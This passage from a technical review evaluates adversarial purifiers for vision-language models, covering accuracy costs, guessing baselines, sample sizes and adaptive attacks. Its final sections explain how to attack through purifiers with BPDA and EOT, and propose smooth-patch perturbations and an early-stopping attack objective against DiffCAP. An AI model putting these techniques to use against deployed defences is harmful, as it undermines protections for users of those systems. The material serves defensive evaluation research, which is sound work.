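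JPEG-DL is more accurate than DiffCAP on unattacked pictures but less accurate on attacked ones. Its accuracy is 34.6% on unattacked pictures and 21.1% at 4/255. Against attacks of that size, DiffCAP gives higher overall accuracy only if more than 45% of the pictures are attacked. But an attacker can use a larger budget, against which JPEG-DL protects far less than DiffCAP. At 16/255, LLaVA's caption score on COCO was 5.0 with JPEG-DL and 109.7 with DiffCAP.

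### Losses on ordinary photographs

Denoising also lowers accuracy on tasks other than reading text. On Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet questions, DiffPure lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy on unattacked photographs from 81.5% to 62.3%. F3 lowered it less, to 74.7% with a noise limit of 24/255 and 72.8% with a limit of 32/255.

The 19-point loss with DiffPure is surprising, because its diffusion model was trained on ImageNet photographs. The amount of noise may partly explain the loss. The setting DiffPure's developers chose for ImageNet adds nearly twice as much noise as the one Fu and colleagues used, which lowered LLaVA's VQAv2 score by 7.2 points. The questions may also have depended on finer details.

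F3 does more damage on VQAv2 than on ImageNet. InstructBLIP's scores there were:

| F3's noise limit | Unattacked | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 75.95 | 24.88 |
| 8/255 | 68.10 | 35.99 |
| 16/255 | 66.27 | 45.39 |
| 32/255 | 63.26 | 54.74 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise F3's strongest setting as a 10-point loss for a 30-point gain, but the loss is 12.7 points. Turning F3 down is a poor way to reduce that loss, because the weakest setting still causes 62% of it and brings only 37% of the gain. The weakest setting's gain outweighs its loss only when more than 41% of images are attacked, compared with 30% for the strongest.

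### Why detail disappears

Fu and colleagues attribute DiffPure's low TextVQA scores to smoothing or distortion of fine features. Small text suffers first because it covers few pixels, so less of the noise averages out. At the setting they used, the typical noise on a pixel value is about 32 of the 255 brightness levels. Over a patch of sky 20 pixels square, the noise averages out to less than 2 levels, so the denoiser can recover the colour well. Over a pen stroke that covers ten pixels, the remaining error is about 10 levels, which can obscure faint lettering.

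Purified pictures differ from the originals more than the attacked pictures do. Fu and colleagues measured the difference for attacked COCO pictures using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel error. They reported 29.8 decibels for DiffCAP and 25.4 for DiffPure, which correspond to typical errors of roughly 8 and 14 levels per pixel value, while the attack could change each value by at most 4. DiffCAP's errors didn't harm LLaVA's captions, but captions don't depend on fine details such as the shape of a digit.

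Diffusion models also invent detail. *Text-Aware Image Restoration with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that diffusion-based restorers often turn degraded lettering into plausible but incorrect text-like patterns. If a restorer replaces a blurred price with a clear but wrong one, the image no longer shows the model or the user any sign that the price is unreliable.

The proposed remedy is to train the restorer together with a component that locates and reads text. *Unified Diffusion Transformer for High-fidelity Text-Aware Image Restoration* (2025) also uses a vision-language model to read the degraded text and guide the restoration. It warns that this model's readings can be unreliable when the text is unrelated to the scene. An adversarial setting would add another problem, because the guiding model would have to read the attacked image.

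### Documents, charts and large pictures

A diffusion model rebuilds a picture from what it learned about its training images. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that DiffPure may distort charts and documents if its diffusion model was trained on natural photographs. Their tests used natural images, so they did not measure this distortion.

Fu and colleagues found that DiffCAP worked better than might be expected on unfamiliar kinds of image. They tested it with CLIP as the classifier, on attacks at 4/255. Accuracy on colour photographs was 75.5% for the originals and 69.2% after purification. Black-and-white sketches showed a similar loss, from 58.5% to 53.1%, and accuracy on handwritten digits was higher after purification (79.6%) than on the originals (75.2%). But recognising one large digit is much easier than reading a column of small ones. Fu and colleagues suggest recalibrating DiffCAP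 for medical or satellite images, where the answer may depend on one small spot, but the results on sketches and digits give little idea of how it would perform there.

Charts seem to be vulnerable to lost detail. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, blurred the pictures in MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about charts, diagrams and other images. Out-of-focus blur reduced Phi-3-Vision's accuracy on questions about figures from 57.6% to 26.8%, while its accuracy on geometry problems barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.3%. A purifier that smooths pictures might do similar damage to charts, and an overall MathVista score would understate it.

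Resolution is a separate problem because diffusion purifiers usually work at a fixed size, while newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL accept images at their original resolution. If a purifier works at 256 by 256 pixels, a common size, a scanned page 2,048 pixels square must be shrunk until letters 24 pixels high are only 3 pixels high. Enlarging the page afterwards doesn't restore the lost detail. The purifier could clean the page in 64 separate tiles, but at DiffCAP's speed of about 1.1 seconds per image, this would take about 70 seconds if it cleaned them one after another, and words might not match where tiles meet.

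### Ordinary corruption is a different problem

Researchers have also put denoisers in front of vision-language models to deal with camera noise, blur and bad weather. Such corruption removes information from the picture but isn't aimed at the model. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that severe noise lowered a LLaVA model's score on GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations, from 61.9 to 57.4. An attack at 4/255, which a person would hardly see, lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on VQAv2 to zero.

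A restorer for ordinary corruption therefore has to supply missing detail, and can recover only a few points of accuracy. A purifier has to break up the attacker's pattern in an image that still has almost all its detail, so if the lettering on a sign is unreadable afterwards, the purifier caused the damage rather than the attack.

Xing and colleagues tested whether restoration helps by corrupting images in five ways and running the results through existing restoration models, some of them based on diffusion. The table gives TextVQA accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which scored 77.9% on the original images.

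| | Corrupted | After a non-diffusion restorer | After a diffusion restorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 65.5 | 69.3 | 38.3 |
| Motion blur | 61.4 | 70.3 | 38.3 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 54.2 | 53.9 | 40.4 |
| Snow | 64.6 | 65.4 | 49.0 |
| Fog | 73.7 | 73.6 | 51.8 |

In every row, the model was 14 to 27 points less accurate on the diffusion restorer's output than on the corrupted image. The other restorers clearly helped with noise and motion blur but made little difference otherwise. On MathVista, fog did not lower Qwen2.5-VL's score of 61.6%, but either kind of restorer lowered it to about 48%.

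Qwen2.5-VL scored exactly 0.00% on the ScienceQA questions with pictures after every restorer, including those that barely changed its TextVQA score. Guessing would do better on multiple-choice questions, so the evaluation probably contains an error. The TextVQA scores look more reliable, because they vary sensibly with the corruption and all the other models tested also did worst with the diffusion restorers. They still don't predict how DiffPure would affect accuracy, because the diffusion restorers aim to produce sharp pictures from badly degraded ones and probably invent more detail than DiffPure would.

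A denoiser trained for a particular corruption can do better. *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* combines image denoisers for 18 kinds of corruption with a language model that repairs garbled questions, and reports an overall accuracy gain of up to 5.5%. However, three of the five models tested, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best when the researchers repaired only the question. Denoising made Gemini markedly worse on images with elastic distortion, which bends the image out of shape.

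In the same study, people answered questions about the corrupted inputs and got about 80% right. Some questions had become unanswerable, so no denoiser could be expected to restore the original accuracy. This limit does not apply to fixed attacks at 4/255, because a person can still read an attacked picture about as well as the original.

Another possible cause of lost accuracy is that the model isn't used to cleaned pictures. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, using features instead of pixels. They connected four models to a shared image encoder and trained a module to move the features of corrupted pictures towards those of the originals. They compared accuracy with and without the module, averaging over unaltered pictures and two levels of corruption.

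For LLaVA-1.5, the module lowered accuracy on counting questions from 54.0% to 49.0%. After Zhu, Huang and colleagues retrained the projection between encoder and language model on the module's output, accuracy rose to 54.7%. So the module had preserved most of the information needed for counting, but the original projection couldn't use it. Retraining the projection on the corrupted features, without the module, gave 55.3%, however. Across four models and nine datasets, retraining with the module beat retraining without it in only 10 of 36 cases.

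A developer could retrain LLaVA's projection on purified images. That might reduce the accuracy lost on unattacked images, but it couldn't recover a digit that the purifier had erased. It would also require changing the model, which using a purifier otherwise avoids.

Some methods for ordinary corruption don't clean the input, or keep the uncleaned version as well. Latent denoising trains the model to cope with damaged features, and it raised the GQA score on unaltered pictures from 61.9 to 63.5. *Robust-U1* (2026) has the model itself restore the picture and then reason over both versions, so details lost in restoration are still available. This is sensible for a blurred photograph, but with an attacked one the model would also receive the attacker's perturbation.

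### Running time

Purification also delays the processing of unattacked images. In tests by Fu and colleagues, JPEG-DL took about 0.01 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 for DiffCAP and 2.3 for DiffPure. DiffCAP's repeated checks of the encoder's output take about 6 milliseconds each and account for little of its total time. Processing a million images one at a time on one graphics processor would take about 300 hours with DiffCAP and about 640 with DiffPure. Both use around 2.5 gigabytes of the processor's memory on top of what the model needs.

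Zhang and colleagues report that, compared with an undefended InstructBLIP, answering a question with DiffPure took 48 times as long on one type of processor and 58 times as long on another. With F3, it took about four times as long.

The factor of about 50 applies to short answers. If a one-word answer takes 0.05 seconds, an extra 2.3 seconds makes it take 47 times as long. If the model spends 5 seconds writing a detailed description, the same delay adds less than 50% to the time. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, F3 loses its speed advantage after 17 or 18 questions about the same picture, because it has to repeat its work for each one.

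## Image-free baselines and sample sizes

A model can answer some questions correctly without seeing the image, such as what colour a banana is, so a correct answer after purification doesn't prove that the model could make out the picture. A model's image-free baseline is its accuracy when given only the questions. A strong attack can push accuracy below that baseline, and a purifier can then recover many percentage points just by restoring the model's ability to guess from the question.

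### Guessing from the question

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed how well guessing worked on the first VQA dataset. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". On questions beginning "Do you see a", always answering "yes" scored 87%. The people who wrote the questions could see the picture, so they rarely asked about something like a clock tower unless the picture contained one.

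VQAv2, which most purifier tests use, was designed to make questions harder to answer without the picture. For each question, Goyal and colleagues showed workers 24 pictures similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The dataset includes the question with both pictures, so a model that doesn't use the picture must get at least one answer wrong. The balance is imperfect because workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, for example when asked about the colour of a banana, since most are yellow. For about another 9%, the most common answer for the new picture was the same as for the original.

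Guessing therefore still earns points on VQAv2, as these scores from the original study show:

| | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 25.98 | 61.20 | 0.36 | 1.17 |
| Question-only model | 44.26 | 67.01 | 31.55 | 27.37 |
| Best model tested, with the picture | 62.27 | 78.82 | 38.28 | 53.36 |

The question-only model is a small network trained on the dataset's questions and answers, without the images. On number questions, the best model that used the images scored only 7 points higher.

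### What current models score without a picture

How much a newer model can guess without the image depends heavily on the answer format. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 960 questions from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two options, and tested 20 models with and without the image. Chance is 50%. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 68.9% with the image and 51.4% without it, while Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 93.5% and 55.2%. The best score without the image was 59.6%, from GPT-4.1.

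At the other extreme, *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that six open models answered 40% to 69% of its basic questions with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. So designers can build a benchmark with a very low image-free baseline.

Some high scores from models tested without images mostly reflect chance. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), 46% of 4,751 questions were answered correctly by at least one of five models with the picture removed. The share was 86% for yes/no questions, but if all five models had guessed at random, at least one would have been right on 97% of them. The 17.5% share for open-ended questions is more informative, because random guessing would get almost none of them right.

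For TextVQA, *Cambrian-1* (2024) reports that models without vision scored nearly 40 points above random guessing. That can't be the baseline in the DiffCAP tests, where LLaVA-1.5 scored only 37.1% with the original pictures. The discrepancy probably arises because some TextVQA evaluations use a separate program to read the text in the picture and add it to the prompt, so the model still receives that text when the picture is removed.

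None of the three main purifier studies, by Fu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues, reports an image-free score for the models it defends. For VQAv2, the question-only score of 44.26% is a usable but rough substitute. It may be too high for a model that never trained on VQAv2's questions, such as OpenFlamingo, which scored only 48.5% with the images. That figure of 44.26% may also be too low for a model with a much better language component than any from 2016.

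### Correcting the recovery share

If L is the image-free baseline, the share of the picture's contribution that survives attack and purification is

corrected share = (D − L) / (A − L)

This is the recovery share with L replacing the attacked accuracy, B. A value of 0% means the model does no better than without an image, and 100% means it has regained its original accuracy.

F3's recovery share with LLaVA-1.5 was 64%, with accuracy at 76.19% on the original pictures and 54.92% after purification. With L = 44.26, the corrected share is

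(54.92 − 44.26) / (76.19 − 44.26) = 10.66 / 31.93 = 33%

The next table gives both measures for several VQAv2 results. Because L is uncertain, it includes a lower value of 30 as well.

| | Recovery share | Corrected, L = 30 | Corrected, L = 44.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffCAP, LLaVA-1.5, 4/255 | 92% | 87% | 80% |
| DiffPure, LLaVA-1.5, 4/255 | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| JPEG-DL, LLaVA-1.5, 4/255 | 61% | 36% | 5% |
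| F3, LLaVA-1.5 | 64% | 54% | 33% |
| F3 with a 16/255 limit, InstructBLIP | 40% | 33% | 4% |

Most of the effect credited to the two diffusion purifiers remains under either assumption. The weaker results depend heavily on L, so interpreting them properly requires measuring L.

The correction is large because these attacks push accuracy far below L. They make the correct answer less likely, even when the model would have guessed it without the picture. For example, a model with no picture may answer "yes" when asked whether there is a clock tower, and usually be right, but an attacker who knows the answer can change the output to "no". In the DiffCAP study, the attack reduced LLaVA's accuracy to zero, which is much worse than guessing.

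Anything that breaks such an attack then looks like a defence. Suppose a "purifier" replaces every picture with a grey square and LLaVA then scores 44.26%. In the DiffCAP test, this would count as a recovery share of 59%, close to JPEG-DL's 61%.

JPEG-DL is more useful than a grey square. After it cleaned the attacked pictures, LLaVA's caption score on COCO was 77.2, against 3.1 with no defence, and a model couldn't score that well by guessing. So when the corrected share is near zero, the model may still be reading some pictures correctly while the remaining perturbation misleads it on others. Overall, though, supplying the cleaned picture would have helped little with answering the VQAv2 questions.

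### Controls for guessing

The most direct control is to run the same model on the same questions without a usable picture. This is quick, but the result can depend on how the tester removes the picture. Kang and colleagues gave most models only the text, and used a uniform grey image for models that can't run without an image. Text alone may make L too low. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B does worse on text-only exam questions than Vicuna, the language model inside it, so LLaVA doesn't simply fall back on its language model when the picture is missing.

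Random noise causes a different problem, because it can make a model decline to answer and so lose credit for guesses it could have made. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) describes a test that offered models "unknown" as an extra option. Gemma-12B never chose it when there was no picture, but chose it for 78% of heavily noised pictures. LLaVA-7B never chose it under any condition. A cautious tester could try text alone, a grey image and a noisy one, and use the highest score as L, since a purifier should beat the best the model can do without the picture.

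A mismatched picture is another useful control. The tester pairs each question with an unattacked photograph from a different question. *Seeing without Looking* includes a stricter variant, in which the object in question is replaced with another and the model is asked whether the original is there. The correct answer is always "no", but LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" in 63% of cases. If a model does this on clean pictures, a "yes" after purification is weak evidence that it has detected the object.

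VQAv2's picture pairs would make an even better test. A tester could attack and purify both pictures in a pair, ask the same question about each, and count how often the model gets both right. A model that guesses from the question alone gives the same answer twice, so it almost never gets both right. Goyal and colleagues scored models this way on unattacked pictures. One model they had trained on the balanced data got both right for only 17.7% of pairs and gave identical answers for 49.4%.

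Reporting results by question type requires no extra runs. Yes/no questions make up 38.4% of the sample of Zhang and colleagues. If an attack made every yes/no answer wrong and a purifier restored accuracy on these questions to the question-only level of 67%, the total score would rise by 26 points even if the model used nothing from the image. Restoring the "other" questions, which are 47.6% of the sample, to their question-only level would add only 13 points. A gain on "other" questions beyond that level is better evidence that the model is using the image again.

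It also helps to count how often a model gives each answer. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) attributes many of the scores that hold up without the image to models repeating one answer that happens to be common in the answer key. This count would reveal a purifier that makes a model answer "2" to most counting questions.

None of the three purifier studies uses blank or mismatched images as controls. Zhang and colleagues report the mix of question types but not the accuracy on each type, and the other two give no breakdown by type.

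### CoDefend's small tests

Even with a good baseline, a score can be off because the tester asked too few questions. Zhu and colleagues don't state how many they used to test CoDefend, but their percentages reveal it. In the same-attack test on VLATTACK, BLIP's accuracy was 52.17% with no defence, 60.87% with the purifier and 65.22% with the purifier and prefix. These are 12, 14 and 15 correct answers out of 23, and no smaller number of questions gives all three percentages. The same reasoning works for the other tests:

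| | Questions, same-attack test | Questions, cross-attack test |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, VLATTACK | 23 | 119 |
| BLIP, BSA | 26 | 131 |
| BLIP, TRANSFER | 18 | 127 |
| BLIP-2, BARD | 32 | 121 |
| BLIP-2, TRANSFER | 31 | 151 |
| Total | 130 | 649 |

A test with 46 questions could produce the same percentages as one with 23, but the totals make this unlikely. Zhu and colleagues held back 20% of their examples for the same-attack test, and 20% of 649 is 130. Elsewhere they report having 121 BARD pictures.

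A 95% confidence interval shows how imprecise such small tests are. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the usual textbook formula, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of correct answers, n the number of questions and z = 1.96. For 15 correct answers out of 23 it runs from 45% to 81%, and for 12 out of 23 from 33% to 71%. These intervals are calculations from the inferred counts, since Zhu and colleagues report none.

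In CoDefend's same-attack test, each of the prefix's gains of 4 to 6 points for BLIP came from just one more correct answer. That is hardly evidence that the prefix helps, even on attacks from its training data. There is better evidence that it harmed BLIP in the cross-attack test, where BLIP gave 8 to 10 fewer correct answers on each attack and 28 fewer out of 377 overall.

In CoDefend's most striking result, the defences stopped every TRANSFER attack on BLIP-2 but barely improved its answers. With the purifier, BLIP-2 answered 59 of 151 questions correctly, up from 56. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the gain is 2 percentage points, give or take about 11, so a moderate improvement is possible. On BARD, however, the number of correct answers rose from 28 to 78 out of 121, and chance can't explain a contrast that large.

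### Comparing purifiers on the same questions

Larger tests leave a surprising amount of error too. DiffCAP's score of 68.5% on VQAv2 comes from 500 questions. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the error is about

1.96 × √(0.685 × 0.315 / 500) = 4.1 points

either way. (Partial credit makes it slightly smaller.) Halving the error takes four times as many questions. The corrected share is more sensitive still, because it divides by a smaller number. With L = 44.26, an error of 4 points in D moves DiffCAP's corrected share by 13 points.

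DiffCAP's lead over DiffPure in that test is 2.5 points. For two separate samples of 500 questions, the error on the difference would be 5.8 points and the lead would mean little. But both purifiers cleaned pictures for the same questions, so the many questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison. Only the disagreements matter. If b is the number of questions that only the first purifier gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, the standard error of the difference is

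√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose DiffCAP alone succeeds on 26 questions and DiffPure alone on 14. DiffCAP then leads by 2.4 points with a margin of error of 2.5, which is borderline. If the counts are 16 and 4 instead, the lead is the same but the margin of error falls to 1.7 points, and it would be reasonable to believe DiffCAP is better. Fu and colleagues don't publish these counts, so a reader can't tell which case applies.

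Pairing can't make up for a very small sample. CoDefend's three extra correct answers out of 23 would be most convincing if the defence had corrected three answers and spoiled none. Even then, if each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. That probability falls below 5% only with at least six changes, all in the same direction.

Comparing scores from different samples can be misleading. Without any defence, LLaVA's CIDEr caption score on original COCO pictures is 115.5 in the main DiffCAP test and 125.9 in a later test against attackers who know the defence. Fu and colleagues used 500 random pictures in the main test and 100 in the later one to save computation. OpenFlamingo's score rose by the same 10.4 points, from 79.7 to 90.1, which suggests that the smaller set was easier to caption. CIDEr's phrase weights may also have contributed,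 because they can depend on which captions are in the sample. The change is nearly as large as DiffCAP's 11-point lead over DiffPure on COCO, so it would be a mistake to compare a purified score from one test with an undefended score from the other.

### Purifiers that give different results each time

The random noise in DiffPure, DiffCAP and F3 also makes their scores vary between runs on the same questions. Suppose that in a 500-question test, a model always gets the same result on 400 questions and has a 50% chance of being right on each of the other 100. A single run's score then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25) / 500, or 1 percentage point. Two runs of the same purifier could easily differ by 2 points, which is most of DiffCAP's lead over DiffPure.

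Averaging ten runs would reduce this deviation to about 0.3 points, but it wouldn't reduce the error from having only 500 questions, so a tester needs enough questions as well as enough runs. Errors on questions that share a picture are likely to be related, so resampling whole pictures gives a more realistic interval than resampling questions.

None of the three purifier studies reports repeated runs of its VQA tests. F3's larger test has 5,000 questions, which reduces the sampling error from about 3 points to 1.4. That makes its overall score fairly precise, but the test doesn't show how often F3 gives a different answer when a user submits the same picture twice.

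## Tests by attackers who know about the denoiser

Almost every score so far comes from a fixed attack, which is designed without considering the purifier. An attacker who knows about the purifier can instead look for image changes that survive it. Many defences for image classifiers seemed strong until researchers tested them with such adaptive attacks, so purifier studies now often include one. Because adaptive attacks are hard to carry out well, a high score under one may mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack was poor.

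### How much the attacker knows

In most writing on the subject, a white-box attacker can see the model's weights and compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. When the system includes a denoiser, attackers also differ in how much they know about it. An attacker may be unaware of the denoiser, may know its method and settings, or may even know the random numbers it will draw, for instance because the system always uses the same random seed.

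Purifier studies stretch the old words to cover these cases, and they do so differently:

| What the attacker knows | Fu and colleagues | Malik and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, but not the purifier | gray-box | black-box | defense-oblivious |
| The model's weights and the purifier's method, but not its random draws | white-box | transformation-aware | defense-aware |

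Malik and colleagues describe a practical black-box defence, but their attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients, and lacks only knowledge of the operations that the user applies to the image. The term "black-box" could easily suggest a much weaker attacker, such as a stranger sending photographs to a commercial service. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker with the same knowledge as having full white-box access to the undefended model.

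### Computing an attack through a purifier

To attack a model and its purifier together, the attacker needs to know how each pixel of the incoming picture x affects the loss after purification. By the chain rule, this gradient is

∇L(x) = J(x)ᵀ · g(P(x))

P(x) is the purified image, and g is the gradient of the loss at that image. The attacker gets g from the model as usual. Most of the difficulty comes from J, the matrix that gives the effect of each input pixel on each purified pixel.

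The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can spoil gradients. It can shatter them by including a step with no useful derivative, randomise them by changing the picture differently on each run, or make them explode or vanish by running a network many times and feeding each output into the next run. Purifiers do all three. JPEG compression rounds numbers, F3 and DiffPure add random noise, and a diffusion purifier runs its denoising network repeatedly.

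A purifier that rounds pixel values can give an attacker a misleading gradient. Suppose it rounds each brightness value to the nearest multiple of 8. It turns 99 into 96 and 101 into 104, so raising a pixel from 99 to 101 raises the purified pixel by 8 levels. But the slope of the rounding function is zero at both points, so an attacker who relies on the gradient will wrongly conclude that small changes have no effect.

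The standard way round this is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real purifier forwards, so that g is computed on the picture the model will see, but replaces J with something simpler when computing the gradient. The simplest replacement is the identity matrix, which treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. This works well for the rounding example because the output follows the input on average.

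Approximating the purifier's Jacobian with the identity matrix works less well when the purifier removes most of what the attacker adds. The approximation treats every pixel change as if it would reach the model intact, so the attacker learns which changes would degrade the model's output, but not which of them the purifier lets through.

Randomness needs a different tool, expectation over transformation (EOT). Instead of fooling one run of the purifier, the attacker tries to fool it on average over its random draws r:

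maximise over δ: average over r of L(F(P_r(X + δ)), Y_true), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker runs the purifier K times at each step and averages the gradients. The random error in the average is proportional to 1/√K, so it falls to 58% of the single-run error with three runs and 22% with twenty. The amount of computation grows in proportion to K.

Computing time limits nearly every adaptive test of a purifier. The version of AutoAttack for randomised defences normally runs two attacks of 100 steps each, with 20 runs per step, or 4,000 forward and backward passes per picture. Zhang and colleagues put the time for such an attack on InstructBLIP with DiffPure at 25 hours on one type of processor and 38 on another. This must be for a single picture, since 25 hours for 4,000 passes is about 22 seconds each. Testing 1,000 pictures would take almost three years on one of the faster processors.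 Their comparison of defences under adaptive attack leaves out DiffPure.

### The lesson from image classifiers

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine had reported that their defences withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, which kept the usual attacks from finding harmful perturbations that still existed. For each of the three kinds of spoiled gradient, the researchers developed an attack that got round it.

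Nie and colleagues, who developed DiffPure later and knew this history, let their attacker compute gradients through the diffusion process. Even so, Lee and Kim argued in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that the standard attacks suited adversarially trained classifiers better than purifiers. With attacks adapted to purification, they measured clearly lower accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The 70.0% that Nie and colleagues reported is therefore best read as an upper limit, as is any accuracy under attack, because a better attack can only lower it.

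There are warning signs of spoiled gradients. One is that attacks made without access to the defended network succeed where white-box attacks fail, which *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls a strong indication. For a purifier, the fixed attack plays the part of the outsider. An attacker who knows about the purifier can always fall back on the fixed perturbation if it turns out to be the more harmful one. On the same pictures and with the same budget, then, a competent adaptive attack must leave accuracy no higher than a fixed one does:

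D under adaptive attack ≤ D under fixed attack

If a purifier test breaks this rule by more than chance, its attack is faulty. Satisfying the rule is much weaker evidence that the attack is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that defences that inject random noise into a network owe much of their apparent robustness to spoiled gradients. Researchers had identified five common signs of this problem, and many treated a defence that showed none of them as genuinely robust. Popovic and colleagues argue that the five signs don't cover every case.

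### DiffCAP at 8/255

Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP, which adds noise until an encoder's output settles, against both kinds of attacker at a budget of 8/255. For the adaptive attack, they made DiffCAP the model's first layer and used the identity matrix as its gradient. The attack ran for 50 steps, and a second version averaged the gradient over three runs of DiffCAP at each step. They used 100 images per dataset.

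The first two rows of the table show CIDEr caption scores, and the others show accuracy in per cent. All scores are for pictures that have passed through DiffCAP.

| | Unattacked | Fixed attack | Gradient approximation | Approximation and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, COCO | 92.4 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 83.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO | 122.2 | 123.4 | 115.9 | 114.9 |
| OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 | 47.1 | 44.6 | 44.5 | 39.5 |
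| LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2 | 69.9 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 66.9 |
| OpenFlamingo, TextVQA | 18.6 | 17.6 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, TextVQA | 25.1 | 22.7 | 24.3 | 21.7 |

On VQAv2, attackers who knew about DiffCAP lowered LLaVA's score by at most about two points more than attackers who didn't. The defended model still scored 65.4%, compared with 74.3% on the original images without a purifier. Fu and colleagues conclude that DiffCAP remains strongly resilient.

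The TextVQA results give reason to doubt the attack. Gradient approximation left OpenFlamingo with 18.2% and LLaVA with 24.3%, while the fixed attack left them with 17.6% and 22.7%. With 100 pictures, OpenFlamingo's 0.6-point gap is less than one question, so chance could easily have produced it. Even so, 50 steps of optimisation against DiffCAP had no measurable effect beyond that of an attack that ignored it. Averaging should have made the attack stronger, or at least no weaker, but in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset, including LLaVA on VQAv2, it left a higher score than gradient approximation alone.

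On COCO captioning with OpenFlamingo, the fixed attack lowered the score by 1.3 points relative to unattacked purified images, while the adaptive attack, which used gradient approximation, lowered it by 12.5. Testing only the fixed attack would have underestimated the damage an adaptive attack can do nearly tenfold.

Fu and colleagues also list scores without DiffCAP for each attack, apparently from showing the same images to the undefended model. For LLaVA on VQAv2 under gradient approximation, the score was 25.7% without DiffCAP and 65.4% with it. If the images were the same, the attacker optimised against the defended system but produced images that mainly harm the undefended one. This is expected with the identity gradient, which steers the attack towards changes that hurt the model without accounting for whether DiffCAP removes them.

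A better gradient might lead the attacker to smooth changes, which the identity gradient gives no reason to try. Even at the minimum noise level that DiffCAP had to reach in this test (t = 0.04), the typical noise on a pixel value is about twice the attacker's largest change, so a change to a single pixel is lost in the noise. But if the attacker shifts a whole patch of 14 by 14 pixels in the same direction, the noise largely averages out over the patch, and the shift is about six times as large as the noise that remains. A denoiser would probably keep much of that shift. It isn't clear how much the attacker would gain, because smooth changes may harm the model less than fine ones.

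The stopping rule is another possible target. An attacker could try to make successive outputs of DiffCAP's encoder φ look alike too early, so that it stops adding noise too soon:

maximise over δ: L(F(P(X + δ)), Y_true) + λ · cos(φ(x(t + 0.01)), φ(x(t)))

The weight λ balances causing wrong answers against causing early stopping. Fu and colleagues write that their attack fully exploits knowledge of the stopping rule and the threshold. The attack runs the rule in the forward pass, but its identity gradient carries no information about how changing a pixel would affect the stopping time. The minimum of t = 0.04 would limit how much the attacker gains from early stopping here, but it doesn't apply at 4/255 and below.

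Fu and colleagues attribute the result to uncertainty in how many steps DiffCAP takes for each picture, which they say prevents simple gradient approximations from getting round it. This explains why their attacker's tools fail, but in the classifier defences of 2018 such failures often hid real weaknesses. A more reassuring explanation is that enough noise overwhelms a small perturbation, whoever computed it, but the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

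On LLaVA's COCO captions, under an attack that used gradient approximation at 8/255, DiffCAP scored 11.7 points higher than DiffPure at t = 0.075 and 18.2 points higher than DiffPure at t = 0.02. Against the smaller fixed attacks, DiffCAP's lead over DiffPure at t = 0.02 was under 6 points. A developer who had tuned DiffPure on small fixed attacks would have chosen t = 0.02, which did worse than t = 0.075 here. The budget and the attacker's knowledge both changed, so the comparison doesn't show which of them widened the gap.

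With only 100 pictures, a score of 65.4% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, several times the differences between the attacks. A more informative figure would count a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every attack. Suppose one attack spoils 35 answers out of 100 and another spoils 33, with 25 spoiled by both. The separate scores are 65% and 67%, but an attacker who can try both lowers the score to 57%.

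### F3 and the problem of unequal budgets

Zhang and colleagues tested F3, which uses the model's attention to decide what noise to add, against both fixed and adaptive versions of AutoAttack. These are the VQAv2 scores after F3:

| | Original, no purifier | Fixed attack, 16/255 | Adaptive attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 76.19 | 54.92 | 60.23 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 77.37 | 55.55 | 62.60 |
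| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 80.47 | 47.58 | 50.94 |

Every model scored higher against the attacker who knew about F3 than against the fixed attack. This doesn't break the rule above, because the fixed attack had twice the budget, and a larger budget can do more damage than knowledge of the defence. The table therefore can't show whether knowing about F3 helps an attacker, which is what an adaptive test is meant to measure. That would require the score under a fixed attack at 8/255 on the same model.

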